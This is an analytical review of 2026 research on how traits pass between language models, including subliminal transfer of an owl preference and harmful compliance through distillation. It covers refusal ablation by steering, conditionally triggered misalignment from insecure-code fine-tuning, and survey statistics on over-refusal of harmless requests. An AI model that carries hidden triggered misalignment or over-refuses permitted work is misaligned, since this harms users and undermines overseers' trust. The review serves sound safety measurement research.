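In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three copies of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each on 90 answers that expressed a love of owls. These teacher models then continued 30,000 random number sequences, and a filter discarded every output that contained words. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the remaining numbers and generated sequences to train the next copy, until each lineage had ten generations. Because every generation started from the original weights, the numbers were the only link between one generation and the next.

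The researchers measured the trait by asking each model 20 questions about choosing an animal, three times each, and counting the answers that mentioned owls. They also built an internal probe that measures how far a model's activations have moved from the original model's, in the direction that owl training moved those of the teachers in the other two lineages.

The students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. The researchers tested them with this prompt and with an empty one. The table pools the three lineages and gives probe readings as a fraction of the teachers' reading with the default prompt. The readings for the empty prompt are calculated from the published figures.

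| Model | Owl answers, default prompt | Probit | Probe | Owl answers, empty prompt | Probit | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 100% | not finite | 1.00 | 80% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 0.14 | 0.75 | 1.1% | −2.29 | 0.25 |
| Generation 10 | 21.1% | −0.80 | 0.58 | 0% | not finite | 0.17 |

With the default prompt, generation ten gave owl answers at 21% of the teachers' rate, but its probe reading was 58% of theirs. These figures are on different scales, so they don't show that behavior faded faster than the internal trait. Liability fell by 0.94 standard deviations from generation one to generation ten, and by between 0.80 and 1.11 in the individual lineages.

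The first step lowered liability more, but the exact drop is unknown because the teachers mentioned owls in all 180 answers. The lower confidence limit for their rate is 97.9%, a probit of 2.04, so the drop was at least about 1.9. The original model mentioned no owls in 300 answers, which shows only that its rate was probably below 1.3% and its probit below −2.2.

Any "share of the teacher's trait" therefore depends on the scale and on guesses about the extreme rates. If both confidence limits were the true rates, generation ten would be 34% of the way from the original model's liability to the teachers'. If the original model's true rate were one in a million instead, the share would be 58%. If the original model's rate were at its confidence limit but the teachers missed only one time in a million, the share would be 21%.

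The ceiling also hid differences between teachers. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that differed only in their seed, and all eight mentioned owls every time, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. The teacher with the lowest share left only 444 sequences for training its student, which mentioned owls about as rarely as the original model. Two of the three successful lineages were chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable sequences, so the rates of decay describe these three chains rather than a typical one.

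Ten generations are also too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears. A curve that levels off at 23% fits the pooled rates slightly better than one that falls to zero, but a slow enough decline to zero would look the same over ten generations. All three lineages moved toward the original model, so Felsenstein's threshold model would need its term for a common trend here.

### No owls without the system prompt

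With the empty prompt, none of the 180 answers from generation ten mentioned an owl, but the probe was still positive for every question in every lineage. A threshold model can explain this. In generation one, removing the prompt lowered liability by 2.43 standard deviations. The same drop would take generation ten from −0.80 to −3.23, or about one owl in 1,600 answers, so 180 answers would most likely contain none. A drop of this size would also imply that the teachers' rate with the default prompt was 99.95%, which is compatible with 180 owls in 180 answers. The calculation is fragile because the figure for generation one with the empty prompt depends on two answers from a single lineage.

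Among the students, the probe reading also behaves roughly like a liability. When owl rates are converted to probits, a straight line through the default-prompt results for generations one and ten predicts about one owl answer from generation one with the empty prompt and none from generation ten. The actual counts were two and zero. The teachers don't fit this line. With the empty prompt, their probe reading was 0.63 and 80% of their answers mentioned owls, while generation one with the default prompt had a higher reading (0.75) but a lower rate (55.6%). The same reading can therefore correspond to different liabilities in a model trained on owl text and one trained on numbers.

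A positive reading is weak evidence of a hidden owl preference. In the lineage that had only 444 sequences, generation ten's reading with the default prompt was nearly as high as the successful lineages' readings with the empty prompt. Vo and colleagues therefore tested whether the students' internal changes could produce the trait. They took the direction in which each generation-ten student's activations differed from the original model's, and shifted the original model's activations in that direction.

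At the strongest dose in the main results, the original model mentioned owls in 21% of answers with the default prompt and 19% with the empty one. It never mentioned them when the researchers used the same dose of the direction from the failed lineage or from a control lineage with no owl training. Relative to the model's overall activity, the dose was roughly twice the movement the probe found in the students with the default prompt, and seven times the movement with the empty one. The empty prompt evidently doesn't block owl answers when the dose is strong enough. But the researchers measured the students' directions under the default prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a student holds the full preference without that prompt.

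Vo and colleagues instead favor the explanation that the students learned to show the trait only in the context in which they had trained. They cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which students trained and tested without the system prompt acquired traits about as well as other students. If they are right, the mismatch between training and testing contexts keeps students from showing the trait, and the empty prompt doesn't suppress owl answers in general.

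There is similar evidence for a harmful trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, under 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. This rose to 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers laid out like Python code, a difference of at least 1.9 standard deviations on the liability scale. On one question, the misalignment rate with this prompt peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code. The mixed-effects model can produce that pattern through its derived-model-by-prompt effect, whereas a single liability that rises with the amount of bad data cannot.

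The two explanations are compatible, since context can determine a model's liability while the threshold determines whether it shows. But they make different predictions for a lineage trained with the empty prompt. This lineage should mention owls more often with the default prompt if that prompt makes owl answers more likely in every model, but more often with the empty prompt if matching the training prompt matters. The result that Vo and colleagues cite favors the second prediction, but nobody appears to have run this comparison over a chain of models.

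### Transfer ratios for harmful compliance

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, studied a single step of transfer, but their trait was harmful compliance itself. They weakened refusal in two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, by pushing their activity away from the refusal direction at several strengths. The teachers then answered harmless prompts, and a student of the same model type trained on those answers. A control student trained on answers from the unaltered teacher. The researchers measured compliance on 100 harmful requests and defined the transfer ratio as

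τ = (student's rate − control student's rate) / (altered teacher's rate − unaltered teacher's rate).

The control is needed because distillation can weaken refusal even when the teacher refuses reliably. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that even training on a teacher's safe refusals made students less safe. It suggests that distillation magnified small flaws in the teacher, on which 3.1% of jailbreaks succeeded. That would be inheritance, but the paper also suggests that the students forgot some of their own safety training, which would not be.

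The last column of the table repeats the calculation of τ with probits in place of percentages.

| Model and strength of push | Teacher's rate | Student's rate | τ in percentages | τ in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 1% | 2% | – | – |
| Llama, 0.10 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Llama, 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Llama, 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Llama, 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
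| Qwen, none | 4% | 6% | – | – |
| Qwen, 0.10 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 0.15 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Qwen, 0.20 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, 0.25 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 | 0.57 |

For Qwen, the ratio nearly doubles in percentages but rises by only about half in probits, so part of the apparent acceleration is a ceiling effect. Between the last two strengths, the teacher gained only 9 points because it was already at 83%, while its student gained 19.

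König and colleagues conclude that transfer in Llama has a sharp threshold, with students staying safe until the teacher is badly compromised. The threshold is much less clear when the rates are converted to probits. Suppose a Llama student's liability starts at a level that gives a rate of 0.8% and rises 0.46 standard deviations for each standard deviation its teacher's rises. The student's rates at the four strengths in the table would then be about 3%, 8%, 27% and 32%. With only 100 requests per model, the observed 1%, 5%, 25% and 33% are compatible with this steady relationship. The student at 5% may have inherited a good deal of liability that was mostly hidden because its starting rate was near zero, or it may differ from the control only by chance.

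The two model families seem to differ on both scales. A teacher at 94% produced a Llama student at 25%, and a teacher at 92% produced a Qwen student at 60%.

Converting to probits doesn't make a ratio reliable when the teacher barely changed. At the weakest push, 0.05, the Qwen teacher's rate rose from 4% to 5% and the student's was 7%, one point above the control. The ratio is 1.00 in percentages and 0.75 in probits, but both depend on one extra answer from each model. For the Llama student at 1%, conversion makes the meaningless negative ratio larger. Fitting a threshold model to the counts for all strengths together would avoid dividing by such small differences.

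### Repeated fine-tuning

A trait that passes from teacher to student could grow with each generation. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits, including sycophancy, hopelessness and a tendency to give risky advice. They trained a seed model to show a trait, then trained each new generation from a fresh copy of the original model on the previous generation's output. They used ordinary text in which the trait could appear openly, unlike the text in the owl experiment.

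The traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents amplified the trait, and when a trait grew, the writing usually became less coherent. One model that was supposed to be lucky ended up producing little except emojis. The main exception was preference training in which each model continued from the previous generation's weights and learned to favor its predecessor's answers over the original model's. Some traits grew steadily under this training, but they almost never did when each generation started afresh.

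These results come from a judge's ratings between 1 and 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if its average rating rose by at least 15 points, which is impossible for a chain that starts above 85. The ratings also can't be converted to probits, because an average rating of 40 doesn't mean that 40% of answers showed the trait.

The ratings could also change abruptly. For hopelessness, a seed model trained on 14 examples reached 5% of the scale, two more examples brought it to 40%, and another two took it past 80%. One would expect such a jump near a threshold, although the added examples may also have differed in quality. When the researchers repeated successful chains from the original seed model, 43 of 170 amplified the trait again, but only 1 of 170 did when they also retrained the seed model. The retrained seed models often failed to show the trait at all, so their descendants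 had little to amplify.

The training method may limit how far these findings extend. The main chains of Roe and colleagues and Vo and colleagues, and the students of König and colleagues, all used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that subliminal learning is typically absent when training can change all the weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), however, reports transfer without low-rank adaptation when researchers implant the trait by steering the teacher's activations. The owl result may therefore not hold for every student trained on another model's output.

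### Passing on refusal and safety training

Student models do not always learn to refuse from a teacher's outputs. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse prompts containing a trigger, such as a particular number, and the teachers refused at least 98.5% of those prompts. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs refused 1.7% of the time on average, no more than the models they started from. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities for each next token refused 20.5% of the time, and 85.5% in the best case.

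Liability in the first group could have risen slightly without producing many refusals, but there is no sign that it did. Those students also had little to learn from, because the trigger never appeared in the training prompts. When the researchers counted only answers that repeated the teacher's refusal sentence word for word, every student scored 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time in its own words.

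Students can also acquire a teacher's caution without its tendency to refuse harmless requests. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher steered toward refusal turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its student did not over-refuse.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether student models could inherit a teacher model's resistance to later fine-tuning. The teacher's original training included safety material throughout. The students were ordinary models of the same size, trained either on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's next-token probabilities for text the students wrote. All the models in the table then received standard safety training, followed by fine-tuning on math problems. The rates are averages over four sets of harmful requests.

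| Model | Compliance before math training | After | Rise in points | Rise in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary model, no distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 | 0.87 |
| Student, teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 | 1.72 |
| Student, own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 | 1.32 |

Before math training, the two students looked almost equally safe. Afterwards, one complied three times as often as the other. This is the closest equivalent in refusal to a trait that is carried but not shown, because a floor effect hid the difference between the students until the math training.

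Shang and colleagues measure robustness by how many percentage points the failure rate rises. By that measure, the student that learned from its own text is more than twice as robust as the ordinary model. In probits, however, the student's liability rose more than the ordinary model's, and it ended up safer only because it started further below the threshold. Neither comparison is secure, because the student's starting rate is based on a handful of failures on one set of requests and none on the other three. The teacher shifted least on both scales.

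Safety also transferred between model families. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, complied with 11.9% of harmful requests after math training. Without distillation, the same model complied with 16.7%.

When harmful examples made up 10% of the later training data, the student that had learned from its own text still had some inherited protection. It complied with 51.0% of requests, compared with 57.4% for the ordinary model. From 20% upward, the two were about equally unsafe, although the teacher complied with only 23.2% of requests at 20%.

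## Surveys of released models: refusal as a latent trait

In the sibling and chain experiments, researchers made the models themselves and knew what each pair shared. Surveys test models that companies have released. These models were trained in far more varied ways, so surveys can show whether a continuous scale describes differences in refusal among models in general, and whether one scale is enough. Surveys are less suited to studying inheritance, because most of the related models in them come from the same company and share much more than a base model.

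### Eight benchmarks and 192 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave eight safety benchmarks to up to 192 chat models. The 5,255 prompts include harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and tests of truthfulness. The team collected one answer to each prompt at temperature zero and scored it with the benchmark's prescribed judge.

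They then fitted the two-parameter item response model. Discrimination, or how sharply a prompt separates models, varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and likelihood-ratio tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. Some of that range is probably estimation error. The researchers used half of the language models to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench, and those prompts' estimated discrimination was only 68% as high in the other half. Even so, a threshold model of released models should let the amount of noise vary by prompt.

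The team applied factor analysis to the estimated abilities of 134 models with complete scores to find out how many scales the benchmarks need. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that reproduce the correlations among the eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly, with an RMSEA (a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06) of 0.32. Two factors explained 69% of the variance, and three explained 77%.

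The researchers call one of the three factors refusal strictness. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also refuse more of those in SORRY-Bench, with a correlation of 0.89. These models also tend to refuse more harmless requests that look risky. They score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering such requests, and its correlations with the other two benchmarks are between −0.67 and −0.77.

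In the threshold model, strictness is average liability with its sign reversed, so it is not a liability to be unsafe. A model that got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would improve on all three benchmarks, and a single strictness score cannot represent that improvement. Models seem to differ in this ability, because a correlation of −0.7 leaves about half of the variance in over-refusal unexplained.

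The truthfulness factor links TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer. It is almost unrelated to strictness (a correlation of 0.01), even though Do-Not-Answer is supposed to test refusal of harmful requests. The contextual harm factor links AdvBench with a set of health questions and has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. The study scored only these two benchmarks by matching strings of text, so this factor may partly reflect that scoring method. The researchers consider only the conclusion that there are "at least two" scales to be robust.

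Within refusal, a continuous scale works well. Rankings based on about ten prompts, chosen to suit each model, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. An experiment on HarmBench also supports this. A system prompt telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible raised their estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, where the standard deviation across models is about 1.

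When the instruction was to be cautious about everything, a check for improbable patterns of answers flagged only 18% to 20% of runs with two of the three wordings, compared with 10% of unaltered models. Most of these runs looked like the ordinary behavior of a stricter model, as expected if the instruction had shifted a single liability. With the third wording, however, the check flagged 70% of runs. It flagged at least 80% when the instruction applied only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. Each of these percentages comes from about ten runs.

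Models with equal ability can fail on different prompts. A 40-prompt test could not distinguish 41 pairs of models on any benchmark, yet these pairs differed on a median of 1,052 prompts, about a fifth of the total. Some of this is noise, since repeated runs of one model differed on 2.8% of prompts in one benchmark and 25% in another. The mixed model would represent the rest with its derived-model-by-prompt and base-model-by-prompt effects.

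None of this is evidence of inheritance, because factor analysis cannot show what causes a common factor. Pupils' exam marks, for example, can share a strong common factor whether the pupils inherited their ability or had the same teachers.

### Do all harmful requests share a scale?

One scale might still be enough for harmful requests alone. Zhang, Patel and colleagues conclude in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. They tested 61 model configurations on 3,150 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, with ten answers to each prompt. The largest factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variance as the next largest, well above their minimum ratio of 3. On a second dataset, with one answer per prompt, the ratio was only 3.31.

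Sampling noise may explain part of that drop. The researchers simulated answers that depended on a single factor. That factor appeared to explain 24% of the variance with one answer per prompt, 73% with ten and over 85% with thirty. A survey that collects one answer per prompt can therefore make refusal look more fragmented than it is. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why one factor fit poorly in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, because each ability there combines answers to hundreds of prompts.

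Many of the 61 configurations are also near-duplicates, because they come from 16 models from five developers, most of them tested at several sampling settings. A single scale failed to capture a large difference between developers. All 16 configurations of xAI's Grok complied most often in English, at 22.0% on average, compared with 12.3% in Bengali, while OpenAI's GPT models often complied most in Swahili or Javanese. On the second dataset, eight GPT configurations joined the group that did worst in English and eight Grok configurations left it, so the difference wasn't a fixed trait of either model family.

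Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached the opposite conclusion about HarmBench. They used published results for 81 models on 398 of its prompts and counted an answer as safe only if two automated judges both gave it a perfect score. They could not use three other refusal datasets because models passed 92% to 94% of the prompts on average, leaving too little variation to analyze.

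The researchers fitted models with one or more scales to 80% of the answers and predicted the rest. The best one-scale model assigned the actual answers an average probability of 72% (a geometric mean, calculated from the published log-loss). A model with separate scales for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text assigned them 77%.

Most of that improvement comes from copyright. The scale for direct requests correlates at 0.785 with the scale for embedded requests but only at 0.451 with the scale for copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it, which has little to do with refusal. Without the copyright prompts, a second scale still helped in all five random splits, but it raised the average probability only from 74.6% to 75.7%. A single liability is therefore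 a reasonable approximation for direct and embedded requests in this collection, but a bad one when copyright prompts are included.

The same study compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had equal overall scores. Their pass rates differed on 13 of the 398 prompts. When the researchers matched models within each of the three types of request, only one prompt still showed a difference. This suggests that developers differ more by type of request than by individual prompt. But the groups contained only 21 and 11 models, and the researchers warn that matching within types can hide real differences between developers.

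### Testing near the threshold

Spagliardi and colleagues used item response models to shorten safety tests. They had answers from between 29 and 82 models on each of their six benchmarks. Their adaptive test re-estimates a model's latent safety after every answer and then picks the prompt that should be most informative. The information from a prompt is

I = a² × P × (1 − P),

where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the probability of a safe answer. Information peaks when P is 50%. With this logistic curve, a prompt on which a model complies half the time gives about 13 times as much information about its latent safety as an equally discriminating prompt on which it complies 2% of the time. (The ratio was about 5 with the normal curve used earlier.) Choosing harder prompts can therefore reduce the floor effect at its source, whereas converting a rate of 0% or 0.1% to a probit only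 stretches a poor measurement.

The number of prompts saved varied a lot between benchmarks. On a benchmark with 5,694 prompts, the adaptive test needed only six to produce a ranking of ten held-out models that correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. On HarmBench, it did no better than choosing prompts at random. On SafetyBench, it did worse than random selection, which reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 prompts, while the adaptive test had not reached it with 3,000.

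Latent scores also spread out models with similar percentages of safe answers. On the 1,000 prompts of the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their latent scores ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that models at 95.7% and 99.9% can differ by nearly five units. This gap depends on few answers. A score of 99.9% means one unsafe answer in 1,000, and a second would lower the model's log odds of a safe answer from 6.9 to 6.2. The two models' log odds differ by 3.8, so much of the gap comes from the change of scale. Latent and raw scores rank the models in nearly the same order, with correlations of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

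### Too little and too much

All these models assume that more latent safety always makes the desired answer more likely. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this is wrong for many behavioral tendencies, which they call propensities. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest average payoff. An agent that is too risk-averse takes the $10, and one that is not risk-averse enough takes the 1% chance of $500.

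They model success as a band:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_l)) × σ(a(b_u − θ)).

Here σ is the logistic function, θ is the agent's propensity, b_l and b_u are the lower and upper ends of the band, a is the steepness of the curve, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The factor containing b_l is small when θ is below the band, and the factor containing b_u is small when θ is above it. The researchers also make the curve steeper for narrow bands. For a band from −1 to 1 and a starting steepness of 1, success is certain in the middle, about 57% likely at either end and 7% likely one unit outside the band. If b_u is infinite, its factor equals 1, which leaves the ordinary one-sided curve as a special case.

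Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested 12 models on four propensities: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used system prompts to push the models to seven levels of each propensity, and the estimated propensities mostly tracked those levels. Adding propensities to a predictor based on the capabilities each question requires produced a small but statistically significant gain in AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks, averaging 0.019. The gain on familiar benchmarks was 0.0015 and not significant. These comparisons show that propensities add some predictive information, but they don't test whether a two-sided curve predicts better than a one-sided one.

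They also did not include refusal. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), provides questions for 28 propensities, but none for refusal or harmful compliance. Each of its 8,376 questions is designed to test for either too much or too little of a propensity, not both.

A one-sided curve is enough to describe whether a model complies. Higher liability means more compliance with both harmful and harmless requests, though complying is desirable only for the harmless ones. OR-Bench-Hard and HarmBench fit this pattern, with one-sided curves that slope in opposite directions. Success is limited to a band of liability when a test requires both refusal and compliance, for example if a model passes only by refusing a harmful request and answering a harmless one that resembles it.

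A band also appears when the best response is a partial answer, as it may be for a biology question with both medical and dangerous uses. The threshold model can handle this with two thresholds, as it does for graded labels. If the thresholds are at −1 and 1, and liability has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the AI model gives a partial answer 68% of the time. Moving the mean by two units in either direction lowers this to 16%, because the AI model then usually refuses or usually complies in full. The two-sided model therefore describes a different outcome more than it competes with the liability model.

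### How steady are model families?

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, report that refusal and compliance vary less within model families than between them. They report testing 21 open-weight models (the results table lists 22) on four benchmarks, with one answer per prompt. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refused, and harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that drew an unsafe answer.

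The statistical test of family differences uses ToxiGen, a large collection of statements about minority groups. The published result for over-refusal matches a comparison of six models, three generations each of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The probits in the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Over-refusal | Probit | Harmful compliance | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.62% | −1.50 | 0.03% | −3.43 |
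| Llama 3 8B | 17.08% | −0.95 | 0.05% | −3.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.61% | −1.37 | 0.11% | −3.06 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 3.24% | −1.85 | 0.02% | −3.54 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 2.67% | −1.93 | 0.02% | −3.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.32% | −1.84 | 0.01% | −3.72 |

Over-refusal is steady across Qwen generations but varies across Llama generations. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a rise from 6.62% in Llama 2 to 8.61% in Llama 3.1, but their description omits the generation in between, which had a rate of 17.08%. They acknowledge that neither difference between the families was statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

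They also note that the variance of harmful compliance within each family is below 0.01 squared percentage points. This is weak evidence of stability because of a floor effect, where rates near zero differ little even when the underlying probits differ. The rates of two models with probits of −3.5 and −3.0 have a variance of only 0.006, while the same 0.5 gap between probits of 0 and 0.5 gives a variance of about 183.

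After conversion to probits, the Llama models' harmful compliance spans 0.37 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.34 between the two family averages. Repeating the test on probits gives p-values of about 0.02 for over-refusal and 0.05 for harmful compliance, which somewhat strengthens the case for a difference between the families. But the test assumes that both families vary equally, which they clearly do not in over-refusal, and three models per family are too few for a firm conclusion on any scale.

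The conversion also can't correct for the judge's errors. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, and the rates of harmful compliance from the two judges had a correlation of only 0.356. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 0.11% and 1.12%, a difference of 0.78 probits, which is twice the range among the three Llama models. A judge that mislabeled one safe answer in 2,000 as harmful would produce a rate of 0.05% even if the model never complied. For over-refusal, where the rates are higher, the correlation between the judges was 0.990.

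Harmful compliance was less rare on OR-Bench, where it fell across Qwen versions from 4.30% in Qwen 1.5 to 0.33% in Qwen 2 and 0.16% in Qwen 2.5. The total fall is roughly 1.2 standard deviations on the probit scale, but its size is uncertain because 0.16% represents about one answer.

The audit also groups models by product line more than by descent. Meta did not make Llama 3 by fine-tuning Llama 2, so any resemblance between them comes from the company's data and methods. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise attribute the stability they see to post-training. Grouping by company can also separate closely related models. The 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in the audit is a Qwen base model that DeepSeek trained on the answers of its own R1 model. On OR-Bench it gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of toxic prompts, while Alibaba's own Qwen 2.5 model of that size gave none. With about 650 prompts, this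 puts the two models at least about 1.5 standard deviations apart, even though their weights are closely related.

If models differ in refusal strictness, over-refusal and harmful compliance should be negatively correlated. One of the audit's main findings was a correlation of only −0.032 on OR-Bench, which Al Hasan and Biswas take to mean that the two are independent. That figure depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of toxic ones. Without Airavata, the correlation calculated from the published rates is −0.38. With it included, the rank correlation is −0.31. There are too few models for either figure to be conclusive, but both are negative.

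### Pedigrees without behavior

Laufer and colleagues have assembled the real pedigrees that a study of inheritance needs. Their data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models contain 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tuned child and about 120 million sibling pairs, and some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. The number of sibling pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence, because a single parent with 500 children produces 124,750 pairs. The number of separate base models matters more for estimating heritability.

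The researchers could follow only traits that developers record when they upload a model. The licence changed in 15% of inheritances and the task in 23%, usually in consistent directions. One could trace a lineage's compliance rate the same way, but the data contain no refusals or harmful answers. The pedigrees also have gaps because developers report ancestry themselves. Models of different sizes from one release, such as Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion parameters, count as unrelated unless someone linked them.

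Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded the behavior of 192 models but listed them by developer, without the pedigrees also required. The ancestry of a few is clear from their names, such as Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B, which Nous Research built on a Llama model. Others are available only through a company's servers, and their ancestry is often secret.

Joining the two halves would require testing derived models from many bases on the same prompts, with the same judge, system prompt and sampling settings, and publishing the number of compliant answers to each prompt. The records would also need to include how much each model was trained beyond its base, on what data, and whether its developer deliberately removed refusal. If the true level share were 0.6, two well-measured derived models from each of 100 bases would be enough to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.06. Collecting 20 answers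 per model to each of 500 prompts would produce two million answers, about as many as Zhang and colleagues collected for their survey of languages.
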